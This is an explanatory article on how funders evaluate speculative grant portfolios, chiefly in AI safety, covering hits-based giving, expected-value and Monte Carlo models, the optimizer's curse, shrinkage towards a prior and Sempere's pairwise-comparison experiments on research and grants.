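# Evaluating speculative grant portfolios before and after the fact

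## What a speculative grant portfolio is and why its success is hard to measure

A speculative grant is one that a funder expects will probably achieve little but makes for a small chance of a very large benefit. A speculative portfolio is a set of such grants. Most of them fail, so the funder relies on one or a few *hits*, grants whose benefit is large enough to make up for the failures. Foundations that back early-stage science, campaigns to change laws, or research into the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often hold such portfolios. It can remain unclear for decades whether a portfolio has succeeded.

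Hits-based giving is the policy of accepting many failed grants for the sake of a few large successes. Karnofsky (2016) set out this policy in *Hits-based giving* for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that mainly gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. He wrote that the organisation would support work with more than a 90% chance of failing if the expected value was high enough. Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In his example, one grant of $1 million is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths, while another of the same size has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. The second has an expected value of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5,000 = 500 deaths prevented, so Open Philanthropy would regard the two as equally promising.

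That example gives no reason to prefer the gamble. Karnofsky's reasons for expecting risky grants to do better were partly historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick paid for the early research behind the contraceptive pill. One such grant could make up for a great many failures in a portfolio. He conceded that these cases might reflect survivorship bias, since nobody had counted the failed projects, but he thought the pool of comparably prominent philanthropists was small.

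He also drew an analogy with venture capital. According to *High-risk, high-reward philanthropy*, 40% of venture capital deals return less than the investor put in. That failure rate is much lower than 90%, but the resemblance is that a few investments earn most of the money. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when a few very large values make up much of the total, and hits-based giving assumes that the benefits of grants are distributed this way.

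Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, now states the policy more cautiously. In *Hits-Based Giving*, the organisation expects some grants to have no impact, many to perform about as predicted, and a few to account for a disproportionate share of the good. It suspects its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to lean towards safer grants.

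### What a count of hits can show

The obvious way to test the policy is to count its hits. In December 2018, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with limited resources, proposed such a study in a post titled *How many hits does hits-based giving get*. But simple arithmetic shows that a small number of hits is weak evidence of whether the policy works.

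If a funder makes 20 grants, each with an independent 5% chance of being a hit, the portfolio will yield one hit on average. But each grant has a 95% chance of missing, so even a funder who estimated the odds exactly right has a 0.95^20, or about 36%, chance of getting no hits.

An observer does learn something from the empty result. Suppose she began by thinking it equally likely that the grants each had the 5% chance the funder claimed or that they had no chance at all. Zero hits is 36% likely in the first case and certain in the second, so she should still put the probability that the funder was right at 0.36 / (0.36 + 1), or about 26%. Success can also mislead. If the true chance was only 1% per grant, the portfolio would still produce at least one hit 18% of the time. Telling a good hit rate from a bad one takes far more than 20 grants.

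Assuming that the grants succeed or fail independently is also optimistic. Suppose all 20 grants depend on a premise that has a 50% chance of being true, such as that a certain line of research can work at all. Each grant has an independent 10% chance of being a hit if the premise is true, and no chance if it is false. Each grant still has a 5% chance overall, but the probability of no hits rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9^20, or about 56%.

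Outsiders' impressions of a funder do not help much either. Open Philanthropy wrote that it did not require strong evidence before funding something, defer to expert opinion, or expect to be able to justify its grants fully in writing. Karnofsky expected outsiders to see the organisation as overconfident and underinformed, and admitted a real risk that they would be right. He named some differences they could look for, such as whether a funder states its doubts and works hard to learn the case against its own ideas. Still, if failure and scepticism are both normal under the policy, a well-run portfolio can look for years like one whose funder is deceiving itself.

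### Four obstacles

Any method that improves on counting has to deal with four difficulties: results arrive late, benefits have no common unit, nobody observes what would have happened without the grant, and a few grants produce most of the value.

Open Philanthropy made the first of several large grants to David Baker's protein-design laboratory at the University of Washington in 2017, and Baker won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. Coefficient Giving now lists the laboratory among its hits. It lists gene drives, a genetic technology aimed at malaria, among the bets that have not succeeded. Its funding has advanced the science but has not yet saved lives. A grant of this sort is hard to score because it may have failed, or it may be at the stage Baker's laboratory had reached in 2020, four years before the prize. An evaluator who judges such grants early will record some future hits as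 failures, but waiting is also a problem because the funder keeps making similar grants in the meantime.

Even once a grant has produced a result, evaluators must put a value on that result before they can weigh it against the portfolio's failures. Businesses can use profit, but philanthropy has no equivalent single metric (Coefficient Giving, 2025) and no mechanism that moves money from worse funders to better ones. Some causes have a natural measure, such as blood lead levels for a programme against lead poisoning. For a goal such as lowering the probability of a global catastrophe from bioterrorism, Coefficient Giving finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis of single grants less illuminating, and relies more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking. Most AI safety grants also lack a natural measure. They may fund a research paper, a year of someone's training or work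 on a bill, and there is no common unit for comparing their value.

It can be unclear whether a grant did good or harm, as well as how large its effect was. Karnofsky noted that he had chosen his historical hits for the size of their effects, not for whether the effects were good. Forbes India's *Change agents* recounts that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation gave $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017, when the laboratory professed a strong focus on safety. OpenAI later became one of the leading AI developers. An evaluator could easily call the consequences large, but would have to judge whether a stronger OpenAI made the world safer before counting them as a benefit.

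A funder can claim credit only for the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without its grant. If a project would have found the same money elsewhere three months later, the grant brought the work forward by only three months, however well the project turned out. Open Philanthropy gave this as a reason to hesitate over any grant that would suit another funder, because it might be acting only slightly faster than the other funder or paying for something the other had rejected for good reasons. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant, so every figure for a funder's contribution relies on an estimate of it.

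With a heavy tail, an error in that estimate for a single grant can change the result for the whole portfolio. Suppose a funder makes 20 grants of $100,000 each, $2 million in all, and that their benefits can be expressed in dollars. Eighteen achieve nothing, one is worth $200,000, and one is worth $10 million. The total is $10.2 million, or $5.10 for each dollar spent. But if other funders would probably have backed the most successful grant anyway, and this funder deserves only a tenth of the credit for it, the total falls to $1.2 million, a loss of 40 cents on each dollar spent. Adjusting the credit for the other 19 grants could lower the total by at most $200,000.

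### Three separate questions

People who ask whether a grant worked may mean whether it produced something, whether the funder caused the result, or whether the decision was good given what the funder knew at the time. A case from outside AI shows that the answers to these questions can differ widely.

The Jones Act is a century-old American law that restricts shipping between US ports. *Giving Tuesday* (Zvi, 2026) reproduces a fundraising letter from Balsa Research, a small organisation that works to reform the law. The letter quotes a calculation by Dylan Matthews of Coefficient Giving. Some teams at Coefficient Giving require 1,000 units of benefit for every dollar they spend. Matthews estimated that, by this standard, they would pay $1.7 million for a 1% chance of bringing the law's repeal forward by ten years. This implies that the earlier repeal is worth 1,000 × $1.7 million ÷ 0.01,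 or 170 billion units.

Suppose a funder makes such a grant, and it leads to reports and meetings with legislators. If Congress then repeals the act, the grant may not be the reason. Campaigners had been pushing for repeal long before, and some oil companies had recently become vocal about what the law costs them. If the chance of repeal was 4% without the grant and 5% with it, the probability that the grant made the difference, given that repeal happened, is one in five. If the act survives instead, as the funder expected, the funder learns almost nothing about whether $1.7 million was a sensible price. That depends on whether the one-point increase and the 170 billion units were reasonable estimates when the funder made them, regardless of what Congress does.

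Ex ante evaluation judges a grant before anyone knows its results, and ex post evaluation judges it afterwards. Ex post evaluation covers what the funded work produced and whether the grant caused it. The quality of the funding decision is an ex ante question, even when someone asks it ten years later, because later facts could not have informed the decision. Confusing the two kinds of evaluation leads evaluators to praise lucky funders and blame unlucky ones. Results across many grants are still evidence about the quality of funders' decisions, most directly when funders wrote down probabilities beforehand. Coefficient Giving's grant investigators do this, so evaluators can check their calibration, meaning how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen.

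### The funders of AI safety

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes. Its funders differ enormously in scale, and Coefficient Giving is by far the largest. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving for research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

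Longview Philanthropy, founded in 2018, mainly advises wealthy donors on where to give. It directed over $60 million in 2025 and is on track to direct around $350 million in 2026, extrapolating from the first half of the year.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, started in 2019, distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) names Tallinn and Moskovitz as backers of research into whether advanced AI could threaten humanity. The fund gave roughly $35 million through 89 grants in 2025. Its method, the S-Process, combines the judgements of several evaluators and funders. Lightcone Commons, a new platform that uses the same method, expected to give about $20 million in its first round (Zvi, *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, 2026) and has since decided those grants.

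Manifund, which Austin Chen founded in 2023, works with much smaller sums. In 2025 it spread about $6 million over 234 grants. It distributes part of its money through regranting, in which individuals receive a budget and make grants from it on a donor's behalf. None of these funders has a secure budget. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Moskovitz's and Tallinn's wealth depends heavily on how well the AI industry does, so a crash in the industry could also shrink the money for safety work.

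The Long-Term Future Fund comes closest to a pure speculative portfolio. It opened in 2017 under the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, and made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of a little over $40,000. Many went to individuals and to projects that had never been funded. Resolution's single grant is more than four times the fund's lifetime total.

The fund closed in August 2026. Its outgoing lead gave three reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*: other grantmakers had entered the field, the managers had other work they thought more valuable, and some of the grants he most wanted to make created legal and reputational risk for the parent charity. About $2.8 million of the remaining balance was to go to existing applicants and similar projects, much of it through Lightcone Commons. About $0.9 million more was to seed a successor,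 the Transformative AI Fund, with a full-time team led by Lowe Lundin. The new fund makes early-stage grants, typically below $150,000, and expects most of them to return little or nothing. It plans to publish quarterly reports on what it funds and why.

The managers did not pass on the old name. The outgoing lead thought the fund's track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and he wanted donors to judge the new team on its own results. By that reasoning, nine years of grants are evidence about the people who chose them, but only weak evidence about what the next fund will achieve.

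## Expected-value models of a single grant

A funder choosing a speculative grant has no results to go on yet. It can still write down its guesses about the grant and calculate the expected value that follows from them. The simplest way is a Fermi estimate, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, in which the estimator splits an unknown quantity into parts that are easier to guess and combines them. For a grant, the usual formula is:

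expected benefit per dollar = probability of success × value if successful × share that would not have happened anyway ÷ cost

Suppose a researcher asks for $100,000 to develop a test that detects deception by AI systems. The funder will count the project as a success if the leading AI companies adopt the test, and guesses that the chance of this is 1%.

The value of success is harder to guess. One approach starts from the price that governments put on a life. The economist Charles Jones notes in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2026) that the US government generally uses $10 million when it sets safety rules, so removing a 1% chance of one person's death is worth $100,000. By the same calculation, if the test would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone in the United States by one in a million, it is worth $10 to each person, or $3.4 billion to 340 million people.

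Somebody else might have developed the test anyway. If the funder thinks this is 80% likely, it can claim only 20% of the value. The expected benefit is 0.01 × $3.4 billion × 0.2 = $6.8 million, or $68 for each dollar spent.

The funder has almost no evidence for the one-in-a-million figure. If the true figure were one in 100 million, the grant would return 68 cents on the dollar, and the funder couldn't detect the mistake from what it knows about the researcher or the budget.

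The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a large American grantmaker, addressed this problem with a similar formula that it called expected return. Paul Brest, who led the foundation, described the method in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* (SSIR) in 2012. The formula weighs a strategy's benefit if it succeeds, and its likelihood of success, against its cost. Brest compared two hypothetical grants. One pays for a counselling programme that costs $100 per teenager and, according to a randomised trial, lowers the pregnancy rate from 7% to 4%. Preventing one pregnancy therefore costs $100 ÷ 0.03, or about $3,300.

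The other grant pays an environmental group to persuade a utilities commission to require renewable electricity. No trial can measure the chance that a single campaign will succeed, and Brest wrote that even experts have no reliable intuitions about the probability of unlikely outcomes. Hewlett tried to narrow the range of estimates by tracking conditions that often precede success, such as a workable technical solution, a political opening, and champions inside and outside government. Brest treated the counterfactual as a separate question and thought that advocacy funders often could not answer it even afterwards.

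The Global Innovation Fund, which invests in new ways of helping people on very low incomes, bases its forecasts on similar estimates: how many people an innovation might reach, how much it would benefit each of them, and how likely it is to succeed.

### Replacing single guesses with ranges

A funder that cannot defend a single number can enter a range instead. For example, it might be 90% confident that the probability of success is between 0.1% and 10%, with 1% in the middle. A Monte Carlo simulation then combines the ranges by drawing a random value for each input, multiplying the values, and repeating this thousands of times. The average of the results is the expected value, and their spread reflects how uncertain the funder is.

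Guesstimate, a web spreadsheet whose cells can hold ranges, and Squiggle, a small programming language, make this easy. In Squiggle, "1 to 100" stands for a lognormal distribution with 90% of its probability between those two numbers. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a bell curve. The distribution has a long upper tail and suits estimates that could be too high or too low by some multiple.

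Suppose the funder is unsure of three inputs in the estimate above: the probability of success, the reduction in risk, and the dollar value of the lives at stake. Each has an independent lognormal distribution with the earlier guess as its median and a 90% range that spans a factor of 100. The other inputs stay fixed.

A 90% range covers 3.29 standard deviations, so the natural logarithm of each input has a standard deviation of ln(100) ÷ 3.29, or about 1.4, and a variance of about 1.96. Multiplying the inputs adds their logarithms, so the variances sum to about 5.88. The mean of a lognormal distribution is its median multiplied by e raised to half the variance of its logarithm, so the mean here is e^2.94, or about 19, times the median.

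The median result is still $68 per dollar, but the mean is about $1,300. The highest 1% of draws account for more than half of that mean, and 89% of draws are below it. The funder's case for the grant therefore depends on combinations of inputs that the funder considers very unlikely.

The answer also changes sharply with the width of the ranges, which few people can judge well.

| 90% range of each input spans a factor of | Mean divided by median | Expected benefit per dollar |
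|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8 | $570 |
| 100 | 19 | $1,300 |
| 200 | 49 | $3,300 |

A funder who knows less about the grant, and so enters wider ranges around the same medians, gets a higher expected value. The assumption of independence matters even more. If the logarithms of the three inputs had pairwise correlations of 0.5, perhaps because all three guesses rest on the same optimistic view of the future, the mean would be about 357 times the median.

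Simulation adds its own error when the tail is this long. With 5,000 draws, the standard error of the average is about 27% of the true mean, so two runs of the same model can produce noticeably different estimates.

Each draw is an expected value under one set of inputs, so none of these figures describes what the grant will probably achieve. The most likely outcome is still that the companies never adopt the test and the grant achieves nothing.

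### Models of AI safety programmes

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, commissioned the most detailed public models of AI safety grants to help it choose between programmes that draw people into the field. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) covers programmes for working researchers, and a companion analysis covers students.

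The models measure a programme's benefit in quality-adjusted research years, which avoids putting a dollar value on preventing catastrophe. One such year is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (the study of inputs designed to make AI systems fail). A professor's year counts as ten of these and a PhD student's as a tenth of one. The models discount research by 20% for each year of delay and allow for people leaving the field. The benefit is the number of quality-adjusted years with the programme minus the number without it.

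One example is hiring a scientist ten times as able as average to study trojans, which are hidden triggers that make an AI system misbehave. The Center considered trojans research ten times as relevant as research on adversarial robustness. Without the money, the scientist would have done research irrelevant to safety, so one year of work counts as 10 × 10 = 100 years. The adjustments for delay and productivity reduce this to 84. At a cost of $500,000, this is about 170 years per million dollars.

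| Programme | Cost | Quality-adjusted research years | Years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at NeurIPS, a large AI conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| One scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
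| One PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

According to the table, a dollar spent on a conference social buys about 170 times as much research as a dollar spent on a scientist. The social cost only about $15 per person, and the model assumes that it slightly shifted the attendees' later research towards safety. Across roughly 310 attendees, some of them professors, that shift averages half a research year per person. One reader who worked through the published code found this surprisingly high for a single event.

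The estimate of the shift's size came from asking practitioners what they believed and adjusting their answers until they were consistent. By the analysis's own account, this was not a robust way to estimate such an important input. In its calculations, plausible disagreements about the relevance of research topics could change a programme's result more than a thousandfold.

The discount for delay is just as open to dispute. At 20% a year, one research year today is worth as much as six research years eight years from now. Someone who thinks safety research will become 20% more valuable each year, because researchers will have more advanced AI systems to study, would value it at only 0.23 of a research year eight years from now. The adjustments for delay, productivity and leaving the field cut the estimate for the conference social about 14-fold, but cut the estimate for the Atlas Fellowship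 about 70-fold, because its participants were years away from doing any research.

The unit also counts only research. Work by politicians or lobbyists has a value of zero, so the models could not help a funder choose between a research stipend and a campaign for a law. The Center intended the models to support its decisions, not to determine them.

Public models of this kind remained rare. Abramovitch and Chen (2025) complained in *Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”* that it was hard to find any public comparison of AI safety projects by results. GiveWell is a charity evaluator known for publishing its calculations. Abramovitch and Chen began their own comparison with YouTube channels because their audiences are easy to count. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute per dollar. To adjust for quality, they multiply the minutes watched by three scores, for the importance of the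 audience, how well the video conveys its message, and how far the evaluator agrees with that message.

They estimated that good channels produce 150 to 300 of these minutes per dollar. For comparison, they estimated that paying people the average global wage to watch would buy about 10 ordinary viewer-minutes per dollar.

One creator replied that the analysis had undercounted the viewing time of his short videos by about a factor of ten and had put his costs at $24,000, when he had worked four weeks on his grant at $2,000 a week. His corrections raised his score from 18 to 389. Abramovitch defended the higher cost, and thought it should be $26,000, because the creator's unpaid work before the grant also had value. With the creator's viewing figures and the $26,000 cost, the score would be about 120.

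They also disagreed about quality. The analysis rated the creator's long videos at 0.2, a sixtieth of its rating for those of Robert Miles, a well-known AI safety YouTuber. The creator objected, pointing out that one of his own most popular videos was an interview with Miles. He estimated 2.7 instead. Viewing logs and invoices could settle much of the argument about minutes and costs, but no such records exist for quality.

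### Why the best-looking grant disappoints

Even if a funder's estimates are right on average, the grants it selects will tend to turn out worse than it estimated. A grant may rank highest because it is good or because the funder overestimated it, so the funder is more likely to select grants it has overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and gives an example in which three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the option with the highest estimate will fall short of that estimate by an average of 0.85.

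The effect weakens when the options' true values differ, though more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction to that paper, fixing an error in their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported, although the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time.

Adding candidates makes the highest estimate more exaggerated. With 30 equally good options, it is about two standard deviations too high, as Luke Muehlhauser explained in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. For grants the errors multiply, so the exaggeration can be very large. If the natural logarithm of each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 2, the best-looking of 30 equally good grants will typically appear about 60 times as good as it is.

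The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the curse does not make the choice itself bad. If every estimate is equally unreliable, the grant with the highest estimate is still the best bet, and the funder only overestimates its value. That error matters to a funder with a minimum standard, such as Coefficient Giving's 1,000 units of benefit per dollar, because a grant can meet the standard solely because its value was overestimated. If some estimates are much rougher than others, the funder may well choose the wrong grant, since the roughest estimates produce the most extreme values.

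### Shrinking an estimate towards the typical grant

Karnofsky argued against taking such figures at face value in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), five years before he set out hits-based giving. He objected to ranking charities by rough formulas without asking how reliable each formula was. By that reasoning, he wrote, a person who could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit should let the child drown if she made a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives.

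He illustrated the remedy with a website that ranks beers. The site gives every beer ten imaginary reviews at the average score of 3.66 and then adds the real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews gets (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13, or about 3.97. A beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 gets about 4.70 and ranks higher, as most people would think it should.

The version for grants needs two distributions. The prior describes how much grants of this kind vary in value before the funder looks at this one, and the error distribution describes how far off the estimate might be. If both follow a bell curve, the best estimate is an average of the prior mean and the new estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for the post. When the prior mean is zero, the formula reduces to:

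adjusted estimate = estimate × prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)

For grants, it makes sense to apply this adjustment to logarithms. Suppose the prior has a standard deviation of 1 in natural log units, the error has one of 2, and the funder estimates that a grant is 100 times as good as the typical one. The adjusted logarithm is ln(100) × 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 0.92, so the adjusted estimate is e^0.92, or about 2.5 times as good as the typical grant. If the funder estimated that another grant was ten times as good as the typical one, with an error of only 0.5, the adjusted estimate would be 6.3 times, so the funder should prefer that grant.

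Many funders reduce an optimistic figure by a round amount, such as 90%, to be safe. Karnofsky objected that the right reduction depends on the prior, the size of the error and how extreme the estimate is. In the example above, the estimate of 100 shrinks by a factor of 40. With the same prior and error, an estimate of 10 would shrink by a factor of only about 6, to about 1.6.

He also applied the formula to claims of astronomical benefit from tiny chances. Here the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, on an ordinary scale this time, and someone claims that an action is worth X, with an error as large as X. The adjusted value is X ÷ (X² + 1). A claim of 10 is then worth about 0.1 and a claim of 100 about 0.01, so a more extravagant claim should move the funder less.

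Karnofsky's argument concerns grants whose expected value is a rough guess, so it does not rule out a speculative grant whose odds are well grounded. But the expected value of many speculative grants is a rough guess, because the evidence needed to estimate a one-in-a-million reduction in risk does not exist.

### How wide the prior should be

With the shrinkage formula, much of the guesswork shifts from making the estimate to choosing the prior. Karnofsky admitted that he could not usefully say what the prior for charities should be. A deworming charity, for instance, can be grouped with deworming charities, health charities or charities in general, and nobody knows the average for any of these groups. He preferred to rely on intuition and to say so openly.

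David Barry, a reader of the post, showed how much this choice can change an estimate. He took an estimate that treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, saves a life for $100, and assumed it described a charity at the edge of the top 5%. A typical charity then saves a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% of such charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but for about $260 if they differ by a factor of only 10. Barry thought this difference explained the disagreement between GiveWell and Giving What We Can, which recommended some charities that GiveWell did not.

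For hits-based giving, the choice of prior matters more than almost anything else in the model. With the standard deviation of 1 used above, 90% of grants are between a fifth and five times as good as the typical one, and only about one in 500,000 is at least 100 times as good. A funder who starts from that prior has almost ruled out hits before reading an application. The next table keeps the estimate at 100 and the error at 2, and changes only the prior.

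| Standard deviation of the prior (log units) | Grants at least 100 times as good as the typical one | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 500,000 | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 1 in 90 | 10 times |
| 3 | 1 in 16 | 24 times |

The philosopher Toby Ord made a related objection in the comments. He agreed that estimates need adjusting, but denied that a normal or lognormal prior was right for cases such as tiny chances of enormous benefits. He also thought Karnofsky had confused the question of whether to maximise expected value with the question of how to calculate it. In his view, raw figures from a formula were not correct expected values. Amodei replied that the difficulty was practical but very general. Maximising expected value might be the right goal, he said, but writing out probabilities and payoffs was often a poor way to pursue it because they were too hard to work out.

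Estimating the prior is a more ordinary statistical problem when there are many past results. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same bias in randomised experiments that organisations use to decide which changes to launch. An organisation that runs many such experiments can see how much their measured effects vary. A funder of AI safety research has no comparable record, because it has rarely measured the final value of even one grant.

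### The case for rough models

The optimizer's curse also applies to donors who compare charities informally, without a formula. Coverage Critic (2019) pointed out that such a donor still has uncertain and possibly biased impressions, and still picks the charity that looks best. Nobody can inspect her reasoning to see how large the error might be.

Defenders of rough models argue that outsiders can check them. Readers could question the estimate of half a research year per conference attendee because the Center for AI Safety had published its code, and the YouTube creator could correct his viewing figures because they were in a public spreadsheet. Karnofsky agreed that a formula is easier for outsiders to check, but thought that a very rough one leaves out so much of what the funder knows that the loss of accuracy outweighs this benefit. A funder can avoid this trade-off by using the model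 to examine its own reasoning and then making the final decision by judgement.

An expected-value model can be run backwards to find how large an effect a grant needs to break even. Given the other inputs, the $100,000 grant for a deception test breaks even when success would lower the risk of catastrophe by about one in 68 million. People who cannot agree on the size of the reduction may still agree on whether it is above that threshold.

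A funder can also change one input at a time to see where more evidence would help. In the same example, the share that would not have happened anyway cannot exceed 100%, so a better estimate of it could raise the result at most fivefold. The estimated reduction in risk could easily be wrong by a factor of 100, so the funder should seek expert advice on that estimate. For the conference programmes, the most useful thing to measure was how far attendees changed their research topics. The Center's analysis recommended that future evaluators compare participants' research before and after a programme with that of similar researchers who did not take part.

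## Ranking grants by comparing them with one another

An evaluator can avoid some of this guesswork by comparing grants instead of estimating what each one is worth. Suppose two teams want money to develop the deception test. The 90% range for the value of a working test spans a factor of 10,000, so nobody can say what either grant is worth. But the test would be equally valuable whichever team built it, so if one team has a 5% chance of success and the other has a 0.5% chance, the first grant is worth ten times as much as the second.

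The chances of success are uncertain too. If the 90% range for each chance spans a factor of 10, and all the distributions are lognormal and independent, the 90% range for the value of either grant spans a factor of about 13,000, while the range for the ratio of the two values spans a factor of only 26.

Comparing grants this way works only when they share their largest uncertainty. Suppose the second grant instead pays for a campaign for a new law, and the campaign's value is as uncertain as the test's, but for unrelated reasons. The range for the ratio of their values then spans a factor of almost 700,000, so comparing the grants is harder than valuing either one alone.

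Asking for comparisons also has a practical advantage. Jonas Moss (2022) points out in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* that "How much better is A than B?" is a more concrete question than "What is A worth?"

### From ratios to a scale

The simplest way to collect ratios is to show someone two items at a time and ask how many times as valuable the first is as the second. Nuño Sempere (2022), in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, did this with a web app that uses merge sort to choose the pairs. Merge sort needs at most 45 comparisons to rank 15 items, whereas asking about every pair would take 105. It rules out circular rankings, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but the sizes of the ratios can still conflict.

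Suppose an evaluator judges A to be worth 10 times B, B to be worth 5 times C, and A to be worth only 20 times C. Her first two answers imply that A is worth 50 times C, which contradicts the third by a factor of 2.5. One remedy is to find the scale that fits all three answers best. If a, b and c are the natural logarithms of the three values, the least-squares fit minimises:

(a − b − ln 10)² + (b − c − ln 5)² + (a − c − ln 20)²

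The fit spreads the inconsistency equally across the three answers, changing each by a factor of the cube root of 2.5, or about 1.36. A is then worth 7.4 times B, B is worth 3.7 times C, and A is worth 27 times C. These ratios are consistent, since 7.4 × 3.7 is about 27.

Sempere used geometric means instead. He chose one item as the reference and followed every chain of comparisons that ran steadily up or down between it and another item. If three chains put an item at 60, 20 and 25 times the reference, its score is the cube root of 60 × 20 × 25, or about 31. The scores can depend on which item is the reference. In the example with three items, A is worth 31.6 times C if C is the reference, but 50 times C if B is, because the direct comparison of A with C then drops out. The least-squares fit, which Ryan Carey suggested in a comment on the experiment, does not have this problem.

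To measure how far the estimates for an item scatter, Sempere divided their standard deviation by their geometric mean. For estimates of 60, 20 and 25, this is 22 ÷ 31, or about 0.7. Dividing by the mean allows a fair comparison of scatter between items of very different value.

Consistent ratios may still be wrong. An evaluator who overrates grant A tenfold in every comparison will never contradict herself. She can also avoid contradictions by calculating her third ratio from the first two.

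Vague items also make comparisons less reliable. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports a survey that asked people to trade off AI grants against one another, and readers objected to an item about a 5% improvement in policy. One wrote that 32.5 good explanatory videos would probably improve the US government's competence on AI risk by more than 5%, because he thought its competence was close to zero. He expected any clarification to change his answers wildly.

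### Sempere's two experiments

For the first experiment, in March 2022, Sempere recruited six researchers from the effective altruism community whose judgement he respected. Each spent an hour or two comparing 15 pieces of research, which ranged from a comment on an internet forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory.

The six raters put the items in roughly the same order but disagreed enormously about the ratios between their values. Fin Moorhouse judged the most valuable item to be worth about 126,000 times as much as the least valuable, while Gavin Leech put the ratio at about four trillion.

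Leech thought gaps of this size were easy to justify. He compared *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI, with a short wiki entry that had 100,000 times fewer readers, covered an issue 1,000 times less important, and made 1,000 times fewer new points. Multiplying these gives a factor of 100 billion. But the multiplication assumes value is proportional to each factor and that the factors do not overlap, whereas a book may have many readers partly because its subject is important.

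The researchers also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin's answers implied that one item was worth 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 times another, but he said 33 times when he compared the two directly. Leech had taken particular care to be consistent, yet one pair of items in his results differed by a factor of 10 along one chain of comparisons and 50,000 along another.

Linch Zhang, another participant, doubted that he had useful intuitions about these ratios. He thought that most of the impact of research depends on whether it has a particular effect, such as helping a funder make a better decision. If he is right, estimating the ratio between two reports requires the same guesses about rare events that make either report hard to value.

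Sempere had hoped to treat the combined estimates as roughly correct and to have forecasters predict how the group would value new projects. The contradictions made him sceptical of that plan. He guessed that funders' preferences were just as inconsistent, although he had not tested any funders as a group.

Six months later, *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022) tested comparisons on actual grants. Six researchers, at least four of them from the first experiment, assessed the nine AI safety grants above $10,000 that Open Philanthropy had made in 2018. They estimated each grant's counterfactual value and gave ranges instead of single ratios.

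Each participant was supposed to make the estimates twice, once with the app and once by comparing each grant with a reference grant of the same type. They then compared the reference grants with a year of work by Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher. One participant thought that such a year lowered the risk of an existential catastrophe by 0.03%. Without an anchor like this, the ratios could not show whether the grants were worth their cost, because they would be the same if all nine grants had done a tenth as much good.

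In many cases, the same person's two 90% ranges for the same grant did not overlap. Another problem was that some participants thought certain grants might have had negative value, and a geometric mean only works with positive numbers.

After seeing both sets of estimates, the participants divided 100 points of value among the grants. One participant gave 71 points to a $429,770 grant for research at Oxford on the global politics of AI, and 21.2 to the next best grant. By that judgement, a $1,145,000 grant to the University of California, Berkeley would have needed 189 points to do as much good per dollar as the Oxford grant. Many of the other participants also gave most of their points to one grant.

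About a month after the first estimates, the group discussed the grants for an hour and then estimated again. One participant's new range for the Oxford grant was 0.1 to 1,000 points, and another's was −16 to 54. The other four ranges started between 20 and 48 points and ended between 90 and 233. All six ranges overlap, as Sempere noted, but only between 48 and 54 points, and the widest would overlap with almost any other range.

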